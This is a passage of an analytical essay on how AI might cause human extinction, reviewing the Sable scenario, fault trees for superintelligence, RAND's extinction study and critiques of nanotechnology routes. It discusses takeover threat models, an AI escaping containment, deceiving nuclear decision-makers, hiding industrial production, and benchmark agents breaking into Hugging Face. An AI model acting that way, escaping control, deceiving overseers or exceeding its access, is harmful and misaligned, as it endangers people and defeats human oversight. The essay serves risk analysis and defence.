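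Elsewhere on the site, Yudkowsky and Soares say they picked the setup because it was "plausible and easy to write". They made Galvanic fairly careful so that Sable would face a challenge. For the phase in which Sable expands, they wanted an especially slow and comprehensible scenario from among the plausible ones. These choices suit a teaching example, but anyone who planned defences around Sable's moves would be preparing for a scenario they chose partly because readers could follow it.

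### From a project to a species

A project manager can change the project's plan after a pre-mortem. Humanity has no shared plan for advanced AI, and the plans of individual companies and governments conflict. Asked to explain the same catastrophe, one company might write "we released the system too early" and another "we waited, and a less careful company got there first". Both could be right, but the remedies are opposite, and nobody has a project manager's authority to choose between them.

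Organisers of tabletop exercises partly solve this by inventing an owner. In RAND's exercises, players advise one president or sit in one cabinet, so the sessions end with a list of tasks for that government. The drawback is that a cabinet has no obvious moment to meet when the route to extinction runs through the choices of thousands of companies, none of which is doing anything alarming.

There is also no past case to learn from. Smith and colleagues give the lack of precedent as a reason for using games, which can help people explore a problem before they know which factors matter. Smaller incidents provide some material. After the Hugging Face break-in, investigators had servers to examine and people to question, though they could still argue about what the evidence proved. Investigators can learn a lot from such an incident about how AI agents get into systems where they don't belong,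 but very little about how a disaster would reach the last survivors.

No one can check an explanation of human extinction afterwards, either. Readers can now compare the future history Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 with what happened, and the AI Futures Project, which he runs, says it held up well. That is some evidence that he has good judgement about AI progress over five years, but much weaker evidence that he can judge how people would die, which also depends on biology, war and food supply. The organisers start their exercise in April 2027 because it is the last point in the scenario that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction", and everything that bears on extinction comes after it.

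If humanity survives, we still won't know whether a route described in a pre-mortem was ever likely, because people may have heeded the warning and blocked it.

### Whether anyone has to name the route

People who expect a superintelligent AI to defeat humanity often decline to say how it would do so. They compare the conflict to a chess game against Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion. An ordinary player can be confident of losing without knowing which moves Carlsen will make, and predicting those moves would require playing as well as he does. On this view, the prediction of defeat doesn't depend on knowing the exact route or on any particular story being right. If nanotechnology turns out to be impossible, for example, the AI will use something else.

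Chess ratings make the comparison precise. In the Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. With an advantage of 800 points the expected score is about 0.99, and nobody needs to see a move to calculate it. So it is perfectly reasonable to predict a result without predicting the path. But the formula works because ratings come from the results of earlier games played under the same rules. There are no earlier games between humanity and a superintelligence. Chess players also start with equal forces, and a grandmaster who gives up a queen at the start can lose to someone he would normally beat. How much an AI could do with superior intelligence depends on what it controls at the beginning and how much of the physical world it can reach.

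Even if an AI were certain to win, the comparison with chess would support a prediction of AI takeover rather than extinction. Checkmate usually leaves several of the loser's pieces on the board, so predicting extinction requires a further reason why the AI would then kill everyone. The comparison also assumes an opponent. When many companies and governments each give up a little human control for their own reasons, nobody is playing against humanity, so a difference in skill can't predict the outcome.

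Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that most accounts of losing control of AI, whether through sudden takeover or gradual loss of influence, show that a catastrophe is conceivable but are too vague to guide action. Writers say that an AI's goals could clash with human interests but leave out how it would turn the clash into large-scale damage. Dubber and Lazar fear that people will conclude they can wait for clearer signs, unless AI improves very abruptly.

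Their own route starts with states building AI agents that plan and carry out cyberattacks without human control. They find AI tools that can already handle each of the seven stages of a cyberattack except the last, in which the attacker carries out the mission. In their example, such an agent attacks a country's electoral commission. It learns from stolen documents that officials print the voter rolls a week before the election, and it wipes the records and backups eight days before the election.

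That detail suggests a cheap defence, which is to print the rolls earlier. Dubber and Lazar similarly recommend that states keep these weapons away from rogue actors, research defences against them, and maintain backups for critical infrastructure that don't depend on computers. Naming a route also lets people check its steps against events as they happen. Dubber and Lazar wrote in 2025 that fully autonomous operation was still the weakest link, and a year later the agents in the OpenAI benchmark broke into Hugging Face. Those agents were not military weapons, but the incident is evidence about a step that sceptics might have doubted.

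Dubber and Lazar can be so concrete partly because they chose a disaster smaller than extinction. They define a catastrophe as an event with enormous losses, and put the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 at the lower end of the scale. An attack on power and water could easily qualify, but it would not kill everyone, and they don't claim that it would. An equally detailed account of extinction would need several more steps, each with less evidence behind it. Experiments on the conjunction fallacy suggest that the added detail would also make the story more persuasive without making it more likely.

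The two sides are mostly answering different questions. The chess comparison concerns who would win a conflict, while Dubber and Lazar want to know what to defend. A person could accept that a superintelligence would win and still need to decide whether to spend money on vaccines, food stores or missile defences, and the comparison doesn't help with that decision. A list of well-defended targets also doesn't refute the prediction of defeat. The RAND exercises support the practical side of the dispute. Players who didn't know who had attacked them could agree on some precautions, but the strongest responses depended on who the attacker was.

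Identifying a particular route to extinction helps more when nothing is choosing between routes. Suppose there are five ways to kill everyone and a government blocks one. If the danger was an accident, the risk from that route is gone, but a capable enemy will use one of the other four, so blocking the fifth may only gain time. Refusing to discuss particular routes therefore makes most sense for a hostile superintelligence and least for accidents, wars and economic change, where nobody adapts to the defence.

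Critch and Tsimerman try to cover every route without predicting each one. Their five classes of intent are exhaustive, and they place any event that fits more than one class in the first of those. They note that preventing all five is logically necessary for survival. Having an exhaustive list guards against forgetting a whole kind of cause. But the classes are very broad, and a health ministry can't work out what to stockpile from the label "killing by individuals". For that it needs the story that goes with the class, including the steps the killers could not do without.

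## Tracing the causes back from the last deaths

To find the steps that a route to extinction requires, an analyst can start with the last people alive and ask why they died. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) note in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* that some people have no outside contact for months at a time and that others have several years of food stored. Submarine crews, isolated peoples and people in disaster shelters would be especially hard to reach.

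In one scenario, the last 2,000 people live on a remote island and grow their own food. The analyst has to explain why isolation did not protect them, why they could not adapt, and why their numbers never recovered. A boat of refugees might have brought a pathogen, or soot in the atmosphere might have ruined a decade of harvests. Or the islanders might have lived on for centuries before dying in a volcanic eruption that a larger, richer society would have survived.

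Extinction is hard to explain partly because different places are safe from different things. *No Place to Hide?* examines which regions could best withstand global catastrophes, including nuclear war, large volcanic eruptions, cyberattacks and pandemics. No place is resilient against all of them. Australia does well in the widest range of scenarios, but would still depend on trade and international cooperation. The features that help most often are isolation, self-sufficiency (especially in food), good government and decentralisation, though many of these conflict with one another. The finding doesn't imply that any single event could kill everyone, because a region that would succumb to one catastrophe may survive another. Killing everyone would take an event to which every region is vulnerable, or several events in succession.

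*Extinction of the human species*, a review of the possible causes, rates extinction from threats such as asteroids as extremely unlikely. It concludes that nuclear war, pandemics and environmental damage could be catastrophic, but that it is unclear how plausibly they could cause extinction. The evidence is therefore weakest for the last part of a route, from catastrophe to extinction, which someone reasoning backward has to explain first.

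### Origin, scaling and endgame

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg divide the process of extinction into three phases. The origin is how the damage starts, scaling is how it grows into a global catastrophe, and the endgame is how the catastrophe kills everyone or prevents a long-term recovery. The corresponding layers of defence are prevention, response and resilience. They describe the phases in chronological order, but a pre-mortem works backwards from the endgame. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish five kinds of endgame.

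| Endgame | How it ends humanity | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ubiquity | It reaches everywhere that people could live | A deadly toxin throughout the atmosphere |
| Vector | It travels with people or with things they take everywhere | A pandemic with a long incubation period |
| Agency | Someone or something deliberately seeks out the survivors | A hostile machine intelligence |
| Habitat | The environment can no longer support people | Dust that stops crops from growing for many years |
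| Capability | Society loses an ability that it needs in the long run | A collapsed civilisation that a later disaster wipes out |

The islanders would need a different defence in each case. Turning boats away could save them from a pandemic but not from a failed harvest. A hostile agent is harder to plan for, because it can anticipate and respond to their plans. A loss of capability may take hundreds or thousands of years to end in extinction, so by the time the last people die, the original cause may be long forgotten.

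The analyst then asks how the damage became global. Some catastrophes, such as an asteroid strike, are already enormous when people can first react. Others grow through leverage, meaning one or a few very large steps, as when a handful of people in a chain of command launch a nuclear war. A cascade, such as an epidemic, grows through many moderate steps. It usually leaves more time to respond, unless it moves very fast, goes unnoticed or makes cooperation harder. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors expect automation to create larger systems with no humans in the loop, and perhaps more opportunities for cascades.

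They classify the origin by how many people were involved and what those people knew. A small group might cause a disaster without suspecting the danger, through an accident it knew was possible, or on purpose. A large population might do harm it has not yet discovered, harm it knows about but fails to stop, or deliberate harm, as in a war. Natural disasters form a separate class.

One of their examples is an AI that improves itself unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them from interfering with its objectives. They class the origin as unseen, the scaling as leverage and the endgame as agency. Two other examples involve nuclear war. In one, a false alarm leads to a nuclear winter, and in the other, a conventional war escalates and civilisation never recovers. Nuclear war could therefore be part of several routes, and naming it doesn't explain how the last people die.

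They express the probability of extinction from a given risk as

p = c × g × e,

where c is the probability that it causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that the catastrophe becomes global once it has started, and e is the probability that a global catastrophe then ends in extinction. If c is 0.2, g is 0.1 and e is 0.05, p is 0.001, or one in a thousand. Halving any of the three factors halves p. Cutting a factor from 0.04 to 0.02 therefore does as much good as cutting it from 0.8 to 0.4, although the second reduction looks far larger. A factor close to 1 is often hard to halve at all. A large asteroid that hits the Earth will almost certainly cause a global catastrophe, so it makes more sense to spend money on deflecting asteroids and securing food than on a response in between.

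The formula does not include how one defence may affect another. For example, traffic restrictions during a pandemic slow the disease, but they may also slow research on a treatment.

### Through a catastrophe or through a loss of authority

Sienicki and Sienicki set out two chains of events, only one of which includes a disaster. That chain begins with a hazardous process involving AI, which has serious effects in the real world. The effects spread on a large scale, intervention fails, and civilisation as a whole suffers a catastrophe. Efforts to preserve or restore what is left then fail too, and the outcome becomes permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki allow for steps that happen at the same time and for routes that join the chain partway along.

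In the other chain, which doesn't require a disaster, people transfer important decisions to AI systems, human influence erodes, and realistic ways of regaining it disappear. This chain ends in permanent disempowerment, so anyone who uses it to explain extinction has to add at least one more link showing how people without influence all die.

Each link in both chains needs its own evidence. For instance, researchers have shown that failures can cascade through models of interdependent networks. This is evidence that a local failure could spread, provided real networks depend on one another in the same way, but not that the survivors could never rebuild.

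Sienicki and Sienicki also show how the probabilities of the two chains fit together. Let C be a specified catastrophe that involves AI, E a permanent outcome such as extinction, and Q the probability of avoiding E once C has happened. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

They don't estimate any probabilities, so the equation doesn't show which chain is more likely. As an example with invented figures, suppose that C has a probability of 0.1 and that Q is 0.8. The route through the catastrophe contributes 0.1 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.02. If the probability of reaching E without C is 0.03, the total is 0.05, and someone who studied only disasters would miss more than half of it.

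Q can also mislead on its own. Suppose that ten of 100 possible futures contain the catastrophe and two of those ten end in extinction, so Q is 0.8. A new safeguard prevents seven of the catastrophes, including one of the two that would have ended in extinction. Three catastrophes remain and one ends in extinction, so Q falls to about 0.67. Recovery now looks less likely, even though the number of futures that end in extinction by this route has halved.

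### Fault trees and superintelligence

A fault tree makes it easier to calculate with chains like these. The analyst writes the failure at the top, puts the events and conditions that could produce it underneath, and then does the same for each of those. Gates connect the levels. An AND gate joins the necessary steps of a single route, so the event above it occurs only if all of them do. An OR gate joins alternative routes, any one of which is enough.

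For three events under an AND gate, the probability is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B),

where P(B | A) is the conditional probability of B given A. If the events are independent, A makes no difference to the probability of B, and the analyst can simply multiply the three separate probabilities.

For two independent routes with probabilities p₁ and p₂ under an OR gate,

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

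The product on the right is the probability of escaping both routes. If the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. Adding the two probabilities would give 0.30, because the sum double-counts the 2 per cent of cases in which the conditions for both routes are met.

Engineers have long used fault trees to study the safety of nuclear power plants. Barrett and Baum (2016) built an early fault tree for artificial superintelligence in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis*. They consider an AI that repeatedly improves itself, a process they call takeoff, until it has enough of an advantage over humanity to dominate the world. The top of the tree is a major global catastrophe caused by such an AI.

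This particular catastrophe requires six conditions. Three give the AI its advantage: superintelligence is achievable through takeoff, people build a "seed AI" that can begin the process, and containment fails. The other three make the AI dangerous: human attempts to give it safe goals fail, it does not develop safe goals by itself, and nothing deters it from acting on the goals it has.

Each condition has its own causes further down. People could build a seed AI by designing something new, by emulating a whole human brain, or in some other way, so an OR gate connects these possibilities. Emulating a brain requires scanning it, translating the scan into a digital representation, and running that as a simulation.

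An analyst can easily choose the wrong gate. Barrett and Baum first write that containment fails if limits on takeoff fail or if people fail to contain the resulting superintelligence. They then restate this as the AI both taking off and escaping containment. If each failure has a probability of 0.5 and the two are independent, the OR version gives 0.75 and the AND version gives 0.25. The AND version fits their definitions better, because a superintelligence that stays contained has not gained a decisive advantage.

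Barrett and Baum deliberately leave some choices between AND and OR gates open. AI researchers disagree about whether safety measures built in before takeoff would be enough, or whether people would also have to correct the AI's goals during takeoff. If either kind of measure would be enough, the goals become unsafe only when both fail, which calls for an AND gate. If both kinds are needed, a single failure is enough, which calls for an OR gate. Barrett and Baum label such gates "AND/OR?" and suggest giving each version a probability. This is useful because it shows uncertainty about how the causes combine, as well as how likely they are.

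The tree gives no probabilities for its six conditions because too many of the values are highly uncertain. The catastrophe at the top may also not kill everyone, so adapting the tree to extinction requires a seventh condition, that no one survives. The tree covers only routes that involve a self-improving superintelligence. A terrorist group with an AI-designed virus, or an economy that gradually excludes people, could cause extinction without one.

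### When one cause makes the others likely

Assuming independence can greatly change the answer. Suppose, for illustration, that a route to extinction has four necessary conditions: AI systems come to control most of the world's power, communications and transport; a failure in those systems spreads worldwide; governments can't stop it; and no group of survivors manages to feed itself. Suppose also that experts give each condition a probability of 0.3.

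If the conditions are independent, the probability of all four is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0081,

which is less than 1 per cent. Now suppose that each of the last three has a probability of 0.9 once the earlier ones hold. The result is

0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.219,

which is 27 times as high.

Both results are consistent with what the experts said. A worldwide failure could have a probability of 0.9 if AI controls the infrastructure and about 0.04 if it doesn't, and still have an overall probability of 0.3. An analyst who asks about each condition separately therefore can't tell the two cases apart. The experts also have to say how likely each condition would be if the earlier ones were met.

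Control of infrastructure could make the other conditions more likely. Governments need communications to organise a response, repair crews need electricity and transport, and most people get their food through long supply chains. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how such failures can make one another worse. When communications fail, emergency services struggle to coordinate, and the delay in repairs keeps communications down for longer. Switching the AI off may also become less useful, because an organisation with the legal authority and physical access to do it might have no other way to keep essential services going.

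This is why the number of steps in a route is a poor guide to its probability. Suppose the example had a fifth condition that almost always held when the other four did, with a conditional probability of 0.9. The total would fall only from 0.219 to 0.197. A fifth condition independent of the rest, with a probability of 0.3, would lower it to 0.066.

The same reasoning applies to safeguards. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that safeguards that appear separate may fail together if they rely on the same infrastructure, institutions or information. In the example, halving the probability that AI controls the infrastructure would halve the total, to about 0.11. Suppose instead that governments set up communications that work without the AI, and that enough communities learn to grow and store their own food. If this cuts the probability of each of the last two conditions from 0.9 to 0.3, the total falls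 to about 0.024, a ninth of its original value.

Different routes can also share a cause. If two routes both require AI control of infrastructure, again with a probability of 0.3, and each needs one further condition with a probability of 0.5, then each route has a probability of 0.15. The probability of at least one route occurring is 0.3 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.225, lower than the 0.28 it would be if the routes were independent, because both depend on the same event. Closing one route completely would reduce the risk to 0.15, while halving the probability of the shared cause would reduce it to about 0.11.

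Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give a real example of linked failures on a much smaller scale: the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack elsewhere had forced planes to divert to this airport, which became too congested to keep taxiing and take-off on separate routes. An estimate of collision risk based on a normal day's traffic would have missed this, because the attack removed a precaution that normally kept planes apart.

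But early steps don't always make later ones more likely. A frightening failure might lead governments to build backups and take control away from AI systems before anything worse happened. If each of the last three conditions in the first example had a probability of 0.1 once the earlier ones held, the total would be 0.0003, far below the figure for independent conditions. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy developed better safety practices. They answer that this history shows institutions can adapt, but not that they will do so well enough or soon enough. The case for a high probability therefore depends on how much warning people would get and whether they could still act on it.

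### Checking for missing branches

Even a correct calculation leaves out any route the analyst forgot to draw. A branch called "other" makes a tree formally complete, and Barrett and Baum include several. But experiments with fault trees show that people assign far too little probability to such a branch, and its label doesn't help them find the missing routes.

A classification based on questions helps more. Critch and Tsimerman arrange their five classes in a tree that first separates intentional from unintentional killing, then divides intentional killing by who intended it. An analyst who has thought only about hostile AI will notice that the classes for states, institutions, individuals and unintended killing are empty.

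Critch and Tsimerman count their drone war as intentional based on transferred intent, the legal idea that someone who means to kill one person and also kills another is responsible for both murders.

Every killing is either intended or not, so the question about intent covers all cases. The list of those who might intend it is less clearly exhaustive. Critch and Tsimerman describe individuals as a relatively small group, which leaves no obvious place for a leaderless movement of millions with no formal organisation. Whether the list covers such a movement depends on how broadly one reads "institutions" and "individuals".

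A more important limit is that Critch and Tsimerman deliberately leave out infertility and falling birth rates. They argue that killing is more abrupt and so arguably more urgent to prevent, and they apologise in case the omission is a conceptual or moral failing. Their tree is therefore meant to be complete only for killing. If all births stopped tomorrow, the last person would die within roughly 120 years, possibly of old age and in good medical care. The tree would not include this extinction because nobody would have been killed.

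The argument about urgency is reasonable if people would have time to notice and reverse a slow decline, but weaker if the decline becomes irreversible long before the population is small. In that case, the last chance to act could come as early as it would for a sudden attack.

To cover extinction in full, an analyst could begin with the size of the world's population, which changes only through births and deaths. People die out because deaths rise, births fall, or both. Critch and Tsimerman's question about intent then divides up the deaths, and the births need their own branch. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues include one cause of low births, counting an environmental change that keeps the number of viable offspring below replacement level as a habitat risk.

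Comparing two classifications can also reveal differences that one of them hides. An analyst who sorts disasters only by intent would put the harms from asbestos and fossil fuels in the same class, because nobody intended either. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues separate them by what people knew. Asbestos was widely used before people learned that it damaged health, while many countries kept burning fossil fuels after they knew about the effect on the climate. This difference matters for prevention, because more research could have revealed the danger of asbestos sooner, but countries that already understand a danger need an agreement to stop.

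### Barriers and indicators

Each necessary link in a route is a point where people can interrupt it, and often gives them something to measure in the meantime. The interruptions and measurements for the infrastructure example and the gradual transfer of authority might look like this.

| Link | Barrier to strengthen | Indicator to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors can't feed themselves | Food stores and self-sufficient refuges | How long remote communities could manage without imports |
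| Governments can't stop the failure | Independent communications and rehearsed shutdowns | Time from first alarm to effective action in exercises |
| The failure spreads worldwide | Separate systems and alternative suppliers | Number of essential services that rely on the same AI model |
| AI controls essential infrastructure | Limits on what AI systems may do without approval | Share of operating decisions that no person can overrule |
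| People can't take decisions back | Retained expertise and working alternatives to AI | Whether institutions ever reverse a delegation, and how long it takes |

How much a barrier adds depends on what protection already exists. Some researchers recommend self-sufficient, permanently occupied underground refuges, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention as a possible defence against pandemics and hostile agents. They also cite Nick Beckstead's argument that new shelters would add little, since submarine crews, isolated peoples and existing shelters already offer some protection. This objection is serious for a pandemic but weaker if crops fail for ten years, because a submarine crew eventually runs out of food.

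A government with a small budget may do best to spend it all on the layer where it can reduce the risk by the largest proportion. As it spends more, the cheap improvements there run out and another layer becomes the better investment. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend substantial spending on prevention, response and resilience together when the total budget is large enough. They also recommend early detection, quick responses, and plans that will still work during the disaster. For example, instructions for a power cut should not be stored only on a computer.

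Barrett and Baum attach possible interventions to the branches of their tree. Review boards could examine projects that might produce a seed AI, and technical restrictions could make it harder for a superintelligence to escape containment. A review board could probably supervise a large, dedicated project more easily than a network of AIs that emerged from the existing internet, so it might influence some branches more than others. They also suggest using such a model to choose which earlier events to monitor.

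Sienicki and Sienicki propose replacing the question of how likely AI is to cause extinction with smaller questions that researchers can test and use as indicators. These include how often supervisors detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time, how often they stop it once detected, and how often people preserve or restore essential services after a specified disruption. Detection counts as timely only if an effective response is still possible. Researchers also have to record false alarms as well as successes, because a monitor that raises the alarm every hour would catch every real danger, but its operators would soon stop responding.

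The results apply only to the conditions of the test. If a city switches off its AI traffic and power management for a weekend and staff keep everything running by hand, this shows that the fallback works for two days with trained people, intact equipment and help from the city's neighbours. In a worldwide failure, those neighbours might not be able to help because their own systems would have failed too.

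## Sudden routes: pathogens, nuclear war, atmospheric change and nanotechnology

RAND's tabletop exercises end well short of extinction, but its researchers have also studied whether AI could kill every human being. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, examines nuclear war, pathogens and changes to the atmosphere, and sets out what an AI would need to cause extinction through each. It leaves out nanotechnology, which features in some of the best-known warnings about AI.

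### RAND's three scenarios

Vermeer's Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* describes the project. The team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. People seemed to them too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for an AI to kill them all with any tool it might have. A single convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, so they tried to construct one. They counted only the death of the whole species as extinction, and considered whether an AI could cause it, not whether it would try.

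The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis hard to refute. A team could find several plausible scenarios but no conclusive one, so the hypothesis could stand even if the risk were considerable. Vermeer also doubted that numerical forecasts of AI-caused extinction, which often fall between 0 and 10 per cent by 2100, are much use to policymakers.

| Threat | What the RAND team concluded | Main obstacle to extinction |
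|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction | People and farmland are too widely spread |
| Pathogens | They couldn't tell whether extinction was likely, but couldn't rule it out | Some communities would isolate themselves |
| Very potent greenhouse gases | This is a true extinction threat, but AI's part in it is unclear | Someone would have to hide production on an industrial scale |

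Nine countries hold just over 12,000 nuclear warheads. Vermeer writes that even if an AI launched them all, the explosions could not reach everyone, the fallout could not cover all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. The ash comparison is weaker than the other two points, because less ash might still be enough to kill everyone. *Extinction of the human species* notes that some past cataclysms might have wiped out humans if they had happened today.

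The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) summarises how AI might cause a nuclear war. A government could build AI into its launch decisions. An AI could deceive the decision-makers with political messages or false technical data, or it could gain unauthorised control of nuclear systems through computer networks. These possibilities affect how likely a nuclear war is, but not how many people would survive it.

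For pathogens, the main difficulty is arithmetic. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of 8 billion people would leave about 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. He considers lethality close to 100 per cent achievable by design, so reach becomes the limiting factor. If a disease infects a share r of the population N and kills a share d of those it infects, the number of survivors is

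S = N × (1 − r × d).

The figure of 800,000 holds only if the disease reaches everyone. If it killed every person it infected but missed 1 per cent of the population, 80 million people would survive, a hundred times as many. To leave fewer than 4,000 people, the disease would have to reach and kill more than 99.99995 per cent. Communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood the danger, so the RAND team concluded that an AI would need further ways to find and kill them.

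But 800,000 scattered survivors would be worse off than 800,000 people living in one place. At one survivor in 10,000, a city of 10 million would have about a thousand people left, while most villages would have none. The survivors would have to find food and one another while nothing around them worked. People who had survived by isolating themselves and avoiding infection would be better off, because they would still have their families, neighbours and food supplies.

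The atmospheric scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. The team thought ordinary climate change would not be enough, because people could move to places that remained habitable, if necessary near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. According to Vermeer, a quantity weighing less than the world's annual plastic production could leave nowhere for humans to live. The Sociable quotes the report as calling this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The team adds that it is unclear how AI would help cause it. People already know how to run chemical plants, and an AI would mainly have to contribute concealment.

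Atmospheric change may not be sudden. The oceans absorb heat slowly, so the worst warming could come decades after someone released the gases. People would have time to discover and stop the production, but they would still face the effects of the gases already in the air.

### Four capabilities

The RAND team concluded from the three scenarios that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction. It would need to have extinction as its objective and to control the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants or weapons. It would also need to persuade or deceive people for long enough to succeed, and to survive without human maintenance. Vermeer writes that the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing.

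The last requirement limits when an AI could act. A pandemic would kill the people who run power stations and repair data centres long before it reached the most remote islands. Today, the AI would probably stop working while many people were still alive. Before it attacked, it would need a large force of capable robots, with the factories and mines to maintain them. Anyone watching for this route could look for an economy that no longer needs people.

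A human group that wanted everyone dead could supply some of these capabilities itself. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) distinguishes between people using powerful AI as a weapon and people losing control of it. In the first case, the group would set the objective and do the physical work, and the AI might only have to provide knowledge. The group would still need a way to kill the last survivors, including its own members.

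Vermeer says that none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident. But the report also warns that a collapse would leave survivors much more vulnerable to the next catastrophe, which could be natural. An accidental nuclear war could therefore still lead to extinction through what Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call a loss of capability. Vermeer's claim holds for the direct effects of each weapon, but not for everything that might follow.

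An attacker could also combine these weapons. The Sociable quotes the report's example of an attacker who releases a pathogen and then uses nuclear weapons against surviving population centres, in which case the pathogen need not be more than 99 per cent lethal. A combined attack can succeed even if each weapon would fail alone, so assessing the three weapons separately may understate what a capable attacker could do with all of them. The authors acknowledge that a capable adversary might realistically choose several methods.

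### If an AI is already in control

The Existential Risk Observatory replied to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), objecting mainly to the order of events. The RAND team asked how an AI could kill everyone with a particular weapon while people were still free to resist and hide. The Observatory expects an AI to take control first. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in a territory, because they only need to break resistance.

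Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people in a country of 9 million, or about one in 8,000, and was followed by the country's surrender. The Observatory argues that once an AI had control, it could bring about extinction "by any means and over any timespan". In a discussion below the text, someone who seems to be its author adds that the AI would not need to hurry. It could order some people to kill others, or have them build weapons on a pretext.

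The Observatory also rejects the assumption that an advanced AI would confine itself to nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. It thinks the researchers were trying to predict the plans of something much cleverer than they are. It disputes that the pathogen scenario requires widespread, generally capable robots, because an AI could hire or persuade people to do the physical work. This point is convincing for the early stages of an attack, but less so for the final stage, when the people the AI had hired would be dying too.

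The Rotterdam figure makes conquest look easier than it is. Germany had invaded the Netherlands with an army before the bombing, and the threat of more raids was credible because everyone could see Germany's forces. An AI would need comparable forces, or control over someone else's, before a small number of deaths could make a country surrender. The analogy also understates how long an AI's rule might last. The German occupation ended after five years because Germany had undefeated enemies, and an AI that controlled the whole world would have none.

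One commenter accuses the Observatory of moving the goalposts, since RAND had deliberately limited its study to techniques that could kill everyone. RAND's analysis does cover a different situation, an attack on a population that can still defend itself, while the Observatory considers what could happen after people have lost that ability. Three of RAND's four capabilities would then be easier to acquire, because an AI in control would already command the physical systems, would have less to hide, and could keep people working as maintenance staff until robots were ready to replace them. It would still need the fourth, the objective of killing everyone, and whether it would have that objective is a separate question.

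If the AI took a slow route to extinction, no single event would have to kill everyone, and the RAND team's calculations about single weapons would no longer apply. For example, a population of 8 billion that shrank by 5 per cent a year would fall to one person after about 450 years.

The Observatory approves of RAND's focus on what an AI could do instead of what it would want. It also finds the full report more nuanced than Vermeer's article, and notes that the report treats both deception of nuclear decision-makers and unauthorised control of nuclear systems as serious risks. The Observatory and RAND disagree most about policy. Vermeer opposes halting AI development because he thinks the benefits are too large to give up for such an uncertain danger. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on potent greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance and more research on AI safety. The Observatory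 considers it irresponsible to wait and see, but most of his recommendations would also make sense to someone who shared its view of the danger.

### The argument from nanotechnology

The complaint that an AI might use other weapons applies most obviously to nanotechnology, here meaning machines built with molecular precision. The American engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Cells contain molecular machines, such as the ribosomes that assemble proteins one amino acid at a time. Drexler proposed artificial versions that would bring reactive molecules together in exactly the right positions. They could build stiffer and stronger structures than biology can, and could also copy themselves. "Grey goo" is a feared outcome in which such machines multiply out of control and consume the living world.

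Yudkowsky turned the idea into a way for AI to kill people. In a passage quoted in *Grey Goo Is Unlikely*, he describes "diamondoid bacteria", tiny machines made of a diamond-like material that multiply using sunlight and common elements from the air. They spread through the atmosphere, enter people's bloodstreams and all strike at the same time.

People who take the nanotechnology route seriously argue that evolution has probably not reached the limits of what molecular machines can do, because proteins are soft and hold their shape fairly weakly. Sturdier machines could tear through cell membranes and withstand white blood cells. Supporters also argue that a superintelligence could find out how to build such machines much faster than human scientists could. A small first batch would be enough, because if a machine and all its copies each replicated once a day, there would be more than a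 trillion of them after 40 days.

If every step is right, there would be no last survivors, because airborne machines would reach remote islands as well as cities before anyone had time to go into isolation. Supporters claim only that an AI would have some method at least as good as this one, not that it would choose this one.

The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate who debated Drexler in 2003, made the well-known objection that pushing atoms together isn't enough to make them react as intended. *Grey Goo Is Unlikely* quotes his claim that the builder needs "something very much like an enzyme", a large and intricate group of atoms that activates the ingredients and guides them through the reaction. Enzymes are made of protein and mostly work in water, so a machine that depended on them might have many of the biological limits that Drexler hoped to escape. Drexler replied that his designs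 didn't require tiny fingers to grip single atoms, and that enzymes and ribosomes prove that precise molecular assembly is possible. Hybrids are also conceivable, with biological parts doing some of the chemistry and rigid parts providing strength.

Machines much smaller than a full stop would also need a source of power and some way to navigate through water, which behaves like thick syrup at that scale, or blood, which is thicker still. Each doubling of their number takes as much material and energy as went into all the machines built so far. Sunlight and air supply these at a limited rate, so the first 40 days of doubling don't show that the next 40 would go as fast.

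In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, titotal (2023), a computational physicist who works on nanoscale simulations, reviewed how far researchers had got with building diamond structures by mechanical placement, which obstacles they met and how much machine learning might speed up the work. He had help from Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, and cautions that he is not a specialist in every topic involved. He asked whether an AI could invent the technology in a short time, which is a much narrower question than whether the laws of physics permit it.

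How quickly an AI could invent nanotechnology depends largely on how far calculation can replace experiments. Suppose the invention requires 10,000 experiments, each of which takes a day and depends on the result of the one before. Running them all would take about 27 years, however fast the AI could think between experiments. If the AI could accurately simulate 99 per cent of them, it would need only 100 days in the laboratory. People who expect sudden nanotechnology tend to assume that simulation can replace nearly all the experiments, while people who have struggled with real instruments are more likely to expect that the experiments will have to be run.

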